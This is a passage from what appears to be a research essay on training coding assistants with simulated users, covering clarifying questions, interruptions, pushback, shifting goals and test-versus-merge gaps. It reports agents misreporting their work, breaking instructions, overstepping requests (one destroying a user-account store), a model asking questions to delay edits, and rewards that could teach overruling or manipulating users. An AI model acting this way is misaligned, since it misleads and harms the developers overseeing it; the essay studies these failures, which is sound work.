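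Anthropic had Claude classify its own reasons for stopping. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request made up 13 per cent. Claude also stopped for things like passwords or permission to go ahead. These categories are broad, and a programmer might not call all of them clarifying questions.

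SWE-chat may also contain more small requests than Anthropic's data, since its median turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with about 45 seconds in Anthropic's. This could affect how often the assistant asks questions, because Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The users differ too, since everyone in SWE-chat is an open-source volunteer. The dates are a less likely explanation. Anthropic's data ends in early 2026 and SWE-chat runs to September, but the rate of questions in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable over those months.

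Neither figure shows whether agents ask too rarely, because many turns contain nothing worth asking about. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### When a question is worth asking

Whether to ask depends on what the answer would save and what it would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the answer would change the code, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of answering. An assistant should ask when

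*p* × *L* > *c*.

Both costs can be measured in minutes of the programmer's time. *L* includes noticing the mistake, explaining it and checking the new version, while *c* includes reading the question, finding the answer and getting back to the interrupted work. The table applies this to the late-fee function, with invented numbers.

| Question | *p* | *L* (minutes) | *p* × *L* | *c* (minutes) | Better to |
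|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the daily rates? | 0.95 | 4 | 3.80 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Is there a grace period? | 0.50 | 12 | 6.00 | 1.0 | Ask |
| Does the member discount come before the maximum charge? | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 | 2.0 | Guess |
| Should it round to the nearest cent? | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | Guess |
| Which currency is it? | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | Guess |

If the assistant asks only about the rates and the grace period, the programmer spends 1.5 minutes answering and can expect to lose another 1.4 minutes to wrong guesses, for a total of 2.9 minutes. If it asks all five questions, answering them takes 4.5 minutes. If it asks none, the programmer can expect to lose 11.2 minutes. Asking too many questions is therefore a much smaller mistake here than asking none, which is perhaps the best argument for training with a simulator that answers everything.

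Still, a reward based on tests at the end favours asking all five questions. If the five guesses are independent and any wrong one fails the tests, the assistant passes with probability 0.74 after two questions and 1.00 after five. Because training doesn't penalise questions, even one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering is worth asking, until the conversation reaches its limit of ten rounds. Without a penalty, a model can also use questions for other purposes. One model at Cursor learned to ask them to put off making edits.

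One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each question the assistant asks. The next table shows which questions would then earn the highest expected reward, and what the programmer would lose as a result.

| Penalty per question | Best number of questions | Expected reward | Programmer's expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
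| 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 11.2 |

A penalty of 0.2 produces the two questions the programmer would want. At 0.1 the assistant also asks about the order of the discount and the maximum charge, and answering takes more time than it saves. At 0.4 the assistant scores best by asking nothing, even though it then almost always fails, and the programmer is far worse off than with no penalty. In this example any penalty from about 0.19 to 0.36 gives the right result, but the range would differ for another task.

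A fixed penalty is also the same for a question that takes ten seconds to answer and one that requires a call to the library. And if the penalty applies to each message, the assistant can avoid most of it by putting five questions in one message.

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a missing detail) and recall (the share of missing details that the agent asks about). The score is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five missing details by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent, a precision of 8 per cent and a score of only 14.5 per cent. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its pass rate. Ask-F1 penalises needless questions, but it doesn't penalise a relevant question that takes a long time to answer. It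 also counts a useful question as irrelevant if the benchmark's makers didn't think of it, which could include the kind that nine of the Aporia participants appreciated.

Real answers are also less reliable than the rule assumes. If the programmer's answer is wrong with probability *e* and the assistant follows it, asking reduces the chance of an error from *p* to *e*, and the rule becomes

(*p* − *e*) × *L* > *c*.

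In the TiCoder task about the missing number, the error rate *e* was one half for participants who had to supply the result. At that rate, the question about the grace period would be worthless, because the assistant's own guess is right just as often. Replies such as "you decide" also reduce the benefit, and the programmer still has to read the question. ColBench's simulator is designed to have neither problem, so training with it overvalues questions that people find hard to answer.

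Several newer methods try to estimate *p* before asking. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) uses evidence from running code to find choices that would change the program's behaviour, and asks only about those that earlier answers haven't settled. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026) describes Buddy, an agent for writing software specifications. Buddy predicts the user's answers from earlier conversations and asks only about the decisions it is still unsure about. It asked significantly fewer questions than Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, and its specifications scored higher.

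Researchers have studied the burden of answering, *c*, much less. It probably varies even for the same programmer and the same question. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Someone who has left the agent to work alone may not see a question for half an hour, and the work may stop until they do. *CONTRA* leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work, and researchers can't measure *c* with a simulator that replies instantly.

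## Interruptions and corrections during the work

A programmer watching an agent work can stop it halfway through a change, or let it finish and then tell it what is wrong, without waiting for it to ask a question. The assistant can also interrupt the programmer, for instance by pointing out a bug while they are typing.

ColBench's programming tasks include neither interruptions nor corrections. In the decision process that Zhou and colleagues use, each message is a single action, and the simulator replies only after the message is complete. This causes no problem when the message is one question. But an agent's turn may contain dozens of edits and commands, and a real programmer can step in after any of them or object to the finished code.

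The simulator has no work of its own. It is always waiting for the assistant's next message, so the assistant can't interrupt it and never has to decide whether to keep quiet. The simulator also has to reply to every message, although the one in SWE-Together, a newer benchmark, may stay silent.

### How often programmers step in

In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in 45.7 per cent. They did one or the other in 50.2 per cent.

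The interruption figure is more reliable than the pushback figure, because an interruption leaves a marker in the session log and takes little judgement to count. To measure pushback, Baumann and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to classify each remaining prompt, given the conversation up to that point, as a correction, a rejection ("undo that"), a failure report ("it's still crashing") or no pushback. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model agreed with the human labels 79 times on whether there was any pushback. The overall pushback rate would still be about right if the 21 errors were split evenly between false alarms and misses, but the true rate would be nearer 25 per cent if all of them were false alarms.

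Many interruptions come just before the agent starts to write code. The command that ends Claude Code's planning mode makes up 0.1 per cent of all tool calls, but 14.7 per cent of the last calls before an interruption. Stopping the agent at that point leaves no changes to undo. Other interruptions come later, as when one user asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands, stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

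Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) and changing more than the developer had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned risky or destructive commands. The respondents were volunteers from LinkedIn and a paid survey site describing their own habits, but their answers fit the logs fairly well.

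Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often than new ones. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic explains that new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. A turn without approvals probably also covers more work, which leaves more to interrupt. Users can therefore interrupt more even as they come to trust the agent more, and a simulator with one fixed interruption rate would represent neither group well.

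### What programmers object to

Tang and colleagues describe misreading a request as one of several failures, or misalignments, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for misalignments. It identified 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations as evidence, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the quotations supported. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

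The table shows the seven kinds of misalignment they found. Some episodes belong to more than one kind, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| What the agent did | All episodes (%) | Code editors (%) | Command line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
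| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Faulty code, which hidden tests are good at catching, is only the fourth-largest group of episodes. In a typical case from the largest group, an agent turned a small database change, allowing empty values in one column, into a full migration procedure that the developer hadn't wanted. Tests could pass in such a case. Episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the mix moved away from what tests measure, as broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code over keeping to a developer's limits and reporting honestly.

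Developers often notice a problem by running something. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues print in full, the clues include a failed build, a failing test and a database error. In one episode, the agent had just confirmed that all ten tasks were complete. The developer then tried the feature and found that it needed a column the database didn't have.

Only 9.3 per cent of episodes show a repair within the conversation. In 91.5 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, in 5.5 per cent the developer took over, and in 3.0 per cent the agent corrected itself. Agents may catch their own errors more often than this suggests, because an error that the agent fixed before anyone complained would not normally count as an episode. The logs also omit repairs that developers made by hand without mentioning them.

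In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer's effort was wasted and their trust reduced, but the code and system were not damaged. Another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the eleven, a developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts. The developer reported that existing users' data was gone, and later that another change would have deleted the store again.

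Tang and colleagues don't measure the lost effort in minutes, so their data can't be used to estimate *L*, the loss from a wrong guess, in the rule for asking questions. Wu and colleagues' survey does suggest that supervision is tiring. Half of the respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

### Assistants that interrupt programmers

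A proactive assistant offers help without being asked. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 computer science students write three small Python programs, each with a different assistant. One only answered prompts. Another also sent messages and edited code after certain events, such as a program run or a long pause. The third, Codellaborator, did the same but used its own cursor and a short status note to show what it was doing, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

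In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a proactive feature to Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own projects. The feature offered advice on code quality 229 times, at three kinds of moment.

| When the assistant spoke | Programmers | Engaged with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the programmer pasted several lines | Students | 73 |
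| After the programmer wrote a comment | Students | 69 |
| After a program run | Students | 67 |
| After a commit | Professionals | 52 |
| After an ambiguous request to the assistant | Professionals | 46 |
| After the programmer declined the assistant's edit | Professionals | 31 |

The two groups' percentages aren't comparable, because Pu and colleagues counted actions such as adopting the code or replying, while Kuo and colleagues counted opening the suggestion. Within each study, though, timing made a clear difference. Developers dismissed 62 per cent of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one said they felt "like advertisement". After a commit, the developer has finished a piece of work and is more ready to review it.

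Long pauses were a poor signal of spare attention. Students told Pu and colleagues, who had expected otherwise, that they were often thinking hard about a design or a problem when they paused. Students found the assistant most disruptive while they were writing planned code (18 disruptions). There were only 4 disruptions during debugging, although it accounted for about a quarter of all interactions.

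The effect on speed is less clear. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students completed 12 to 18 per cent more tasks with proactive assistants than with an ordinary chat assistant. But only the proactive assistants could read the student's code, which may explain some of the gain. Pu and colleagues found no significant difference in task time, though their students took less time to interpret each response from the proactive versions, about 19 seconds against 35. The professionals were also faster at interpreting proactive suggestions, at 45 seconds against 101, but these were more often ready-made changes, which are easier to judge than example code.

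Programmers also don't always prefer an assistant that makes them more productive. Chen and colleagues tested a more persistent version that waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offered five at a time instead of three. Students were still more productive with it than with ordinary chat, but half as many preferred it to chat as preferred the less persistent version to chat. The persistent version's prompts also lacked some of the guidance, so the frequency of suggestions may not fully explain the difference.

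Students in the Codellaborator study rated disruption on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.6 for the assistant that only answered when asked, 4.6 for the proactive one and 3.8 for the one that showed its activity. The last two figures don't differ significantly, though eight students said in interviews that the visible activity helped them follow what the assistant was doing. Some students felt they were losing control of the program. One described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan it, and another felt less ownership the more the assistant did unasked.

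All of this evidence comes from small groups using older models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Pu and colleagues used GPT-4. Better suggestions would presumably annoy people less, but even a correct one can interrupt a programmer who is still working out a design. A simulated developer rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so an untimely message doesn't disrupt it.

### What an assistant can't learn without interruptions

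Accepting an interruption is partly a skill, because the agent has to stop, take in the new instruction, and work out which of its earlier steps still make sense. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested open models on mathematics and coding problems and found that their performance often dropped sharply when new information arrived while they were reasoning. Extra guidance in the prompt removed the drop on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the coding problems, so the models seem to have had some of the ability already. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that strong models still had difficulty with interruptions during long tasks on websites. Neither study shows that turn-taking in training caused the weakness, but that kind of training gives models no practice in handling interruptions.

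Showing progress has no value in such training either. Suppose an agent's turn has 20 steps and everything after the fifth is wrong. Let *q* be the chance, after each wrong step, that a watching programmer notices and stops the agent. The expected number of wrong steps is then

(1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁵) / *q*.

If the agent's updates are hard to follow and *q* is 0.05, the agent takes 10.7 wrong steps on average. If clearer updates raise *q* to 0.2, the average falls to 4.8. With a simulator that can speak only at the end, the agent always takes 15 wrong steps, so it gets no more reward for reporting clearly than for reporting nothing.

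The same goes for keeping changes reversible. Suppose a programmer asks for a grace period in the late-fee function, and the agent decides to restructure the library's table of loans as well. If the agent first saved a copy of the table, the programmer can stop it and restore the table with one command. Otherwise, stopping it halfway may leave the table worse off than letting it finish. Hidden tests of the function would give the agent the same score whether or not it saved a copy.

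Programmers can't always be relied on to catch this sort of change beforehand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, and those who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to do so. Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade respondents to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that stay within limits, show what they are doing or can undo it.

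An assistant that speaks unprompted also has to learn when to keep quiet. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) argues for judging assistants partly on whether they do. Kuo and colleagues suggest using developers' reactions as a reward, and their figures are enough for a rough version in which the assistant gains 1 point when a developer opens a suggestion, loses *b* points when the developer dismisses it, and scores 0 when the developer ignores it. Developers opened 46 per cent of suggestions after an ambiguous request and dismissed 23 per cent, so the expected score is 0.46 − 0.23*b*. After a declined edit it is 0.31 − 0.62*b*. Speaking is therefore worthwhile after an ambiguous request if *b* is below 2, but after a declined edit only if *b* is below 0.5.

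If a dismissed suggestion does as much harm as an opened one does good, the assistant should therefore make suggestions after an ambiguous request but not after a declined edit. An assistant could learn this from a simulator that had a record of what the programmer was doing and dismissed suggestions at realistic rates. The observed rates come from only 35 and 39 suggestions, though, and Kuo and colleagues think learning such a policy would need a much larger deployment.

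### Whether pushback means failure

Much of the pushback, at a rate of nearly half, may be ordinary steering rather than a sign of a serious problem. Baumann and colleagues count changes of requirements as corrections, so "on second thought, skip the tests" is pushback even if the agent has done everything right. The following invented messages about the late-fee function would all count too.

| Programmer's message | Label | Likely meaning |
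|---|---|---|
| "I said members pay half" | Correction | The agent ignored something it had been told |
| "Actually, let's charge staff nothing" | Correction | The programmer added a requirement |
| "It still charges for day two" | Failure report | A failure if the programmer had mentioned the grace period |

Several findings favour the steering interpretation. When a language model rated whole sessions for success, 87.5 per cent scored at least 50 out of 100, although SWE-chat misses some abandoned sessions. Pushback reaches 74 per cent of prompts about how applications look, where people often need to see a version before they can say what they want. The pushback rate overall stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while users committed a larger share of agent-written code in the September release than in April's. If pushback mainly measured failure, it should probably have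 fallen, unless users were giving the agents harder work.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* uses a narrower count and reports about 0.05 misalignment episodes per user turn in command-line sessions, roughly a ninth of SWE-chat's pushback rate. Most of those sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Differences in counting explain part of the gap, since one episode can take several messages to resolve and the paper's method discards doubtful cases. But when people checked 30 sessions, they found that the method had caught most of the valid episodes. Much of what SWE-chat counts as pushback is therefore probably milder than misalignment.

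Users' corrections can't all be steering, however. In 36.5 per cent of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, the cause was the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction, as when the user had to repeat the request about the README file.

Penalising every pushback in training would punish useful behaviour, because an agent that shows a rough version early invites more corrections than one that hides its work until the end. To separate the agent's failures from the programmer's steering, researchers could check whether each correction contains new information. If the programmer had already given the information, or it was clear from the repository, the agent failed. If the information is new, the programmer was probably steering, or had left out something the agent should have asked about.

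The logs don't show which of those last two possibilities applies, because they don't record what the programmer had in mind at the start. A study could ask programmers to write down their requirements before the session and compare the list with their later corrections. SWE-chat's links to commits could add evidence, since a programmer who is steering will often build on most of the agent's code, while one who is repairing a failure is more likely to throw it away.

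## Exploratory programming and changing goals

In exploratory programming, programmers find out what they want by building something and looking at it, so they couldn't write down their requirements before a session. *Exploring exploratory programming* (Kery and Myers, 2017) associates it with open-ended tasks, where nobody can specify the program's behaviour in advance and programmers experiment with different possibilities in code. Its examples include prototyping, data science, digital art and learning through play.

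Hidden tests are poorly suited to exploratory programming. Someone has to decide what a function should return before they can write a test for it, and a programmer who is exploring makes that decision late, if at all.

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, use "exploration" in a slightly different sense. They observed programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next lines of code, and found that they switched fluidly between two modes. In acceleration mode, the programmer already knows what to write and accepts a suggestion because it is faster than typing. In exploration mode, the programmer uses suggestions to plan, for instance to find a suitable algorithm or learn an unfamiliar library. In one example, a programmer tries different calls to a plotting library to work out how to finish her task.

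Her goal may well have stayed the same while she looked for a way to reach it. ColBench can represent that kind of search, because its hidden specification fixes what the function must do and any code that does it passes the tests. But it can't represent a programmer who is still deciding what the plot should show.

### Exploring through prompts

Programmers can now explore by prompting an assistant instead of writing the code themselves. People often call this vibe coding, though they disagree about what the term covers. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of definitions from 239 sources, found that many describe a practice guided by intuition, with little explicit planning, while fewer describe supervising a coding agent.

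*Vibe coding* (2025) examined videos of people building software by prompting a model. They set a goal, prompted the model, looked at the result and prompted again, until they had satisfied the goal, refined it or turned to another. One creator asked for a diagram, found that it met the requirements but was "not very pretty", and then used more prompts to refine details such as the arrows, which few people would think to specify before seeing a first version.

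Exploration is probably a common part of vibe coding, even if it is rarely the main reason for it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) sorted the motives that practitioners mentioned in blogs and similar sources. Speed and efficiency made up 62 per cent, learning and experimentation 11 per cent, and creative exploration 6 per cent. But when the survey in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) asked about creative exploration directly, the median answer was agreement at every level of experience.

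### Four kinds of change

A programmer may write "actually, ..." halfway through a session for reasons other than a change of mind. The table lists four possibilities, with invented examples from the late-fee function.

| What happens | Example | Can a fixed hidden specification represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer reveals a requirement they already had | "Members pay half, I forgot to say" | Yes |
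| The programmer discovers a requirement on seeing the result | A DVD 85 days late costs 85.00, and the programmer decides that there should be a maximum | It can contain the maximum, but not the fact that the programmer hadn't thought of it |
| The programmer reacts to an event in the session | The assistant reports that some loans have no due date, and the programmer asks for a list of them | Only if it also says which events lead to which requests |
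| The programmer abandons a goal, or part of one | The programmer drops fees and decides to block overdue borrowers instead | No |

Discovering a requirement is easy to confuse with revealing one already known, because in both cases the programmer ends up stating something the hidden specification could have contained from the start. The difference matters while the assistant is still trying to find out what the programmer needs. ColBench's simulator can give the maximum fee as soon as the assistant asks. A real programmer who hasn't yet seen an 85.00 fine might sincerely reply that no maximum is needed. Showing a few sample fees could then work better than asking, but an assistant has no reason to learn this from a simulator that always knows the answer.

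A reactive intent, a request that the programmer makes only because of something in the session, also depends on what the assistant does. If the assistant never looks at the loans table, nobody learns about the missing due dates and the request never comes up. Two assistants that start from the same opening message can therefore end up with different tasks, and one fixed set of tests won't be fair to both.

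### When the tests keep the first idea

Suppose a version of ColBench lets the assistant show a prototype before it submits its final code. The ten hidden tests are based on the programmer's first idea, the reference code for the late-fee function. That code charges nothing for the first two days, but from the third day it charges for every day, including the first two. The programmer tries the prototype and notices that the fee for a DVD jumps from nothing on day two to 3.00 on day three. This seems harsh, so they ask the assistant to charge only for the days after the grace period.

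| Test | First idea | After the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| DVD, 3 days late | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Book, 10 days late | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| DVD, 6 days late, member | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Four loans within the grace period | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three loans at the maximum charge | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The programmer's change contradicts three of the ten tests. An assistant that makes the change fails those three and scores 0, while one that ignores it passes all ten and scores 1. With partial credit for each test, the first assistant would score 0.7, which is still lower.

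ColBench avoids this problem because its simulator's answers and its tests are based on the same reference code. The problem would appear if researchers made the simulator more realistic by letting its goals change partway through a task without changing the tests.

How much harm this would do depends on whether the assistant can recognise when a programmer has changed their mind. Suppose each conversation contains one late request, which contradicts the tests with probability *r* and otherwise states a requirement that the tests check. If the assistant can't tell which kind it is, it scores 1 − *r* on average by following every late request and *r* by ignoring every one, so training favours following the programmer as long as *r* is below one half. But phrases like "on second thought" often signal a reversal. An assistant that recognises reversals can score 1 every time by ignoring them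 and following the other requests, so it would learn to overrule programmers when they change their minds.

To avoid this, the reward has to follow the latest goal. In the decision-process model, the hidden information *c* would need a time index, and the rule would become

reward = 1 if the final code passes every test for *c*ₜ at the end of the conversation, and 0 otherwise.

The training environment would then have to record how the goal changes and which requirement each test checks, so that it could replace three tests and keep the other seven. It would also need correct results for the new tests, which here would come from a second version of the reference code. Somebody could write that version in advance, or a language model could write it during the session, though the model might put wrong answers into the tests.

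This kind of reward also gives the assistant a reason to influence the goal. If the member discount is hard to implement, an assistant could earn the reward by persuading the simulated developer to drop the feature. Researchers can prevent this by scheduling every change to the goal in advance, but then the simulated developer can't learn from a prototype or react to what the assistant does.

### Scheduled changes

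*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) plans the user's changes of mind in advance. It takes a benchmark task that already has a reliable check, such as a set of tests, and makes it the last step of a conversation. A language model then writes plausible earlier turns that lead up to it. In the late-fee example, the simulated user would start with the older rule and later correct it to the programmer's final idea, which the tests would check. An assistant that follows the correction therefore passes, and nobody has to write new tests.

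In the conversations, the user can reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier detail, or switch to a related task. Each conversation in the main experiment has seven user messages and includes each kind of change twice. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 100 database queries and 50 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Changes during the conversation | Database queries solved (%) | Repository tasks solved (%) |
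|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 86 |
| Two details revealed late | 76 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 77 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 65 | 82 |
| All six changes | 71 | 80 |

Each repository task counts for two percentage points, so most differences in the right-hand column amount to two or three tasks. Revising a detail did little harm in either column. Switching tasks did the most harm on the database queries, and much of that harm seems to come from the assistant losing track of the current goal. When each message also restated everything the user wanted at that point, accuracy after two switches rose from 65 to 75 per cent.

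Some other models did far worse on the repository tasks. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell from 72, 84 and 56 per cent to zero with six changes. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching and reading files. Two models that tended to reach this limit, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, got 200 calls instead, and DeepSeek's score didn't change. The zeros may therefore be due more to the limit than to any failure to understand the user.

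No people took part in these experiments. Most of the simulated user's messages came from templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that," which make a change easy to notice. Each revision replaced a single value, and the user never switched tasks before fully describing the current one. Real programmers are less tidy and sometimes drop a task they have only half explained. The study tested only existing models, so it doesn't show whether training on such conversations would help.

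### A simulated user who finds out what it wants

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes changes in the simulated user's goals depend on the assistant. The user has a tree of wishes that runs from broad to specific, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". A language model builds the tree from a finished piece of work, such as a story. At the start, the user knows only a few of the broad wishes and can't state the others.

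A wish becomes known when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it. Asking "Would you like it to be a cat?" therefore reveals the wish, but "What kind of pet?" gets a vague reply. A draft that comes close, such as one about a dog, can also bring the user closer to realising that they want a cat. The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to one point for a long message.

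This setup models discovery much better than ColBench does. Some untrained models did worse when a prompt told them to help users discover what they want. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, mainly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Training raised Qwen3-8B's discovery score on creative writing to 45.2, compared with 39.0 for the best untrained version.

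The specification is still fixed, since the whole tree exists from the start and only the user's knowledge of it grows. Once the user discovers a wish, it stays in force, so this user could never reverse the rule about the grace period. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some people have no latent preference to discover and form one during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result.

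The training covered writing and drawing, and there is little evidence on programming. The researchers took models trained on creative writing and tested them on ten data-visualisation programs and ten website components, again with simulated users. The best of the trained models scored 58.8 on the visualisations, slightly below the best comparison model's 59.4, and 39.0 on the components, against 37.0.

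In a separate test with real users, 75 crowdworkers each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Among users of the trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the original model with a special prompt. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84 and 80 per cent is one person. The trained model's users also rated the finished text higher and spent less time on the task. These results are mildly encouraging for writing, but they may not carry over to programming, where the work often has to fit an existing code base and pass tests.

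### How often goals change

A fixed specification may be good enough for most training if programmers rarely abandon a goal. Baumann and colleagues found mind changers in only 4.6 or 8.0 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, depending on whether the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. But *SWE-WhatIf*, which replays recorded sessions with new agents, found reactive intents in 23 of 58 tasks (40 per cent).

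These figures measure different things. A model gives each SWE-chat session one label for the user's dominant behaviour, under instructions not to give too much weight to an isolated incident. A programmer who reverses one decision and makes ten precise corrections counts as an expert nitpicker. The programmer in the late-fee example probably does too, because they still want a late-fee function and have changed only how it counts the days. The labels are also wrong often enough to make such a small category unreliable.

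A task counts towards the 40 per cent if it contains at least one reactive intent. Most of these requests add work without replacing the goal, so a task can easily count without the user having changed their mind. The sample also includes only sessions in which the user pushed back at least once, which leaves out the smoothest ones.

Users seem to rarely abandon a goal outright in either collection. *SWE-WhatIf* extracted 491 intents from 89 sessions, and only six had a condition under which the user would drop them. But its method hides some reversals, because it keeps only the final version of a request that a user refines without learning anything new. A simulator built this way could ask for the revised late fee from the start and leave out the programmer's first idea.

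The writing study had a similar result. Kim and colleagues checked all 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in four of them (5.3 per cent).

Reactive intents are therefore probably the more common problem for a simulator with a fixed specification, and they may affect which assistant ranks highest. In the replays, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks without reactive intents and fourth on the 23 with them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on the tasks without them and first on the tasks with them. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact ranks could easily change with repeated attempts.

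SWE-chat's figures also leave out some of the clearest cases of exploration, because a programmer who tries an idea with an agent, dislikes it and throws everything away never commits the log. Combined, the two SWE-chat rates give about 6.6 per cent of recorded sessions. If a fifth of all sessions went unrecorded, and the programmer abandoned the goal in half of those, the real share would be about 15 per cent. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither seems extreme.

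Some exploration may also be hidden inside the recorded sessions. Before committing, users deleted about 30 per cent of the code that agents produced. Baumann and colleagues treat this as inefficiency, though some of the deleted code could have been prototypes that had served their purpose. When a programmer changes direction overnight and opens a new session the next morning, each session appears to have a stable goal.

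The amount of exploratory programming in a dataset also depends on which projects it covers. Most repositories in SWE-chat contain applications or developer tools, and Baumann and colleagues note that they reflect practical engineering more than exploratory programming. Exploratory programming may be much more common in data analysis and digital art, two of the areas that Kery and Myers mention. A researcher could check this by recording every session in such a field, including those where the programmer keeps nothing.

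## Passing hidden tests and being accepted by programmers

A programmer with a clear, fixed goal may still reject code that passes the tests, or keep code that fails them. Because the reward depends on the tests, each disagreement trains the assistant away from what the programmer would choose. The table gives an example of each possible outcome for the late-fee function.

| | Programmer accepts | Programmer rejects |
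|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The fees are right and the function fits the library's other code | The fees are right, but the assistant also rewrote the loans module |
| Tests fail | The programmer said "you decide" about the grace period and the assistant chose one day, but the tests expect two | Members pay the full fee |

Code can be in the top right cell because the tests miss a requirement. A function could pass all ten tests and still pay money to borrowers who return books early, if no test covers a book returned before its due date. Code can also be there because the assistant ignored the project's style, changed more than the request needed, or wrote something that will be hard to maintain.

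Poor maintainability is especially hard to catch with a test, because the code works today. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in a C++ project that asks for one function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output was the same, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error stream. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason not to merge the code.

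The bottom left cell contains valid code that fails because the tests demand something the programmer never asked for or doesn't care about.

### How often maintainers would merge code that passes

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review patches (proposed changes to a project's code) and decide whether they would merge them. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches from five models that had each attempted the same 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were human-written.

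The models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts. On average, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed. These figures are enough to fill in the table roughly.

| Of every 100 attempts | Maintainer would merge | Maintainer would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 21 | 35 |
| Tests fail | Under 2 | Over 42 |

The bottom row is less certain than the top because the maintainers reviewed only 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues. They found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

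The tests were a useful filter, since maintainers would merge 21 of the 56 patches that passed and hardly any that failed. But a reward based only on tests run at the end of a task gives all 56 the same score. If all five attempts at a task pass, training does not favor the one a maintainer would merge.

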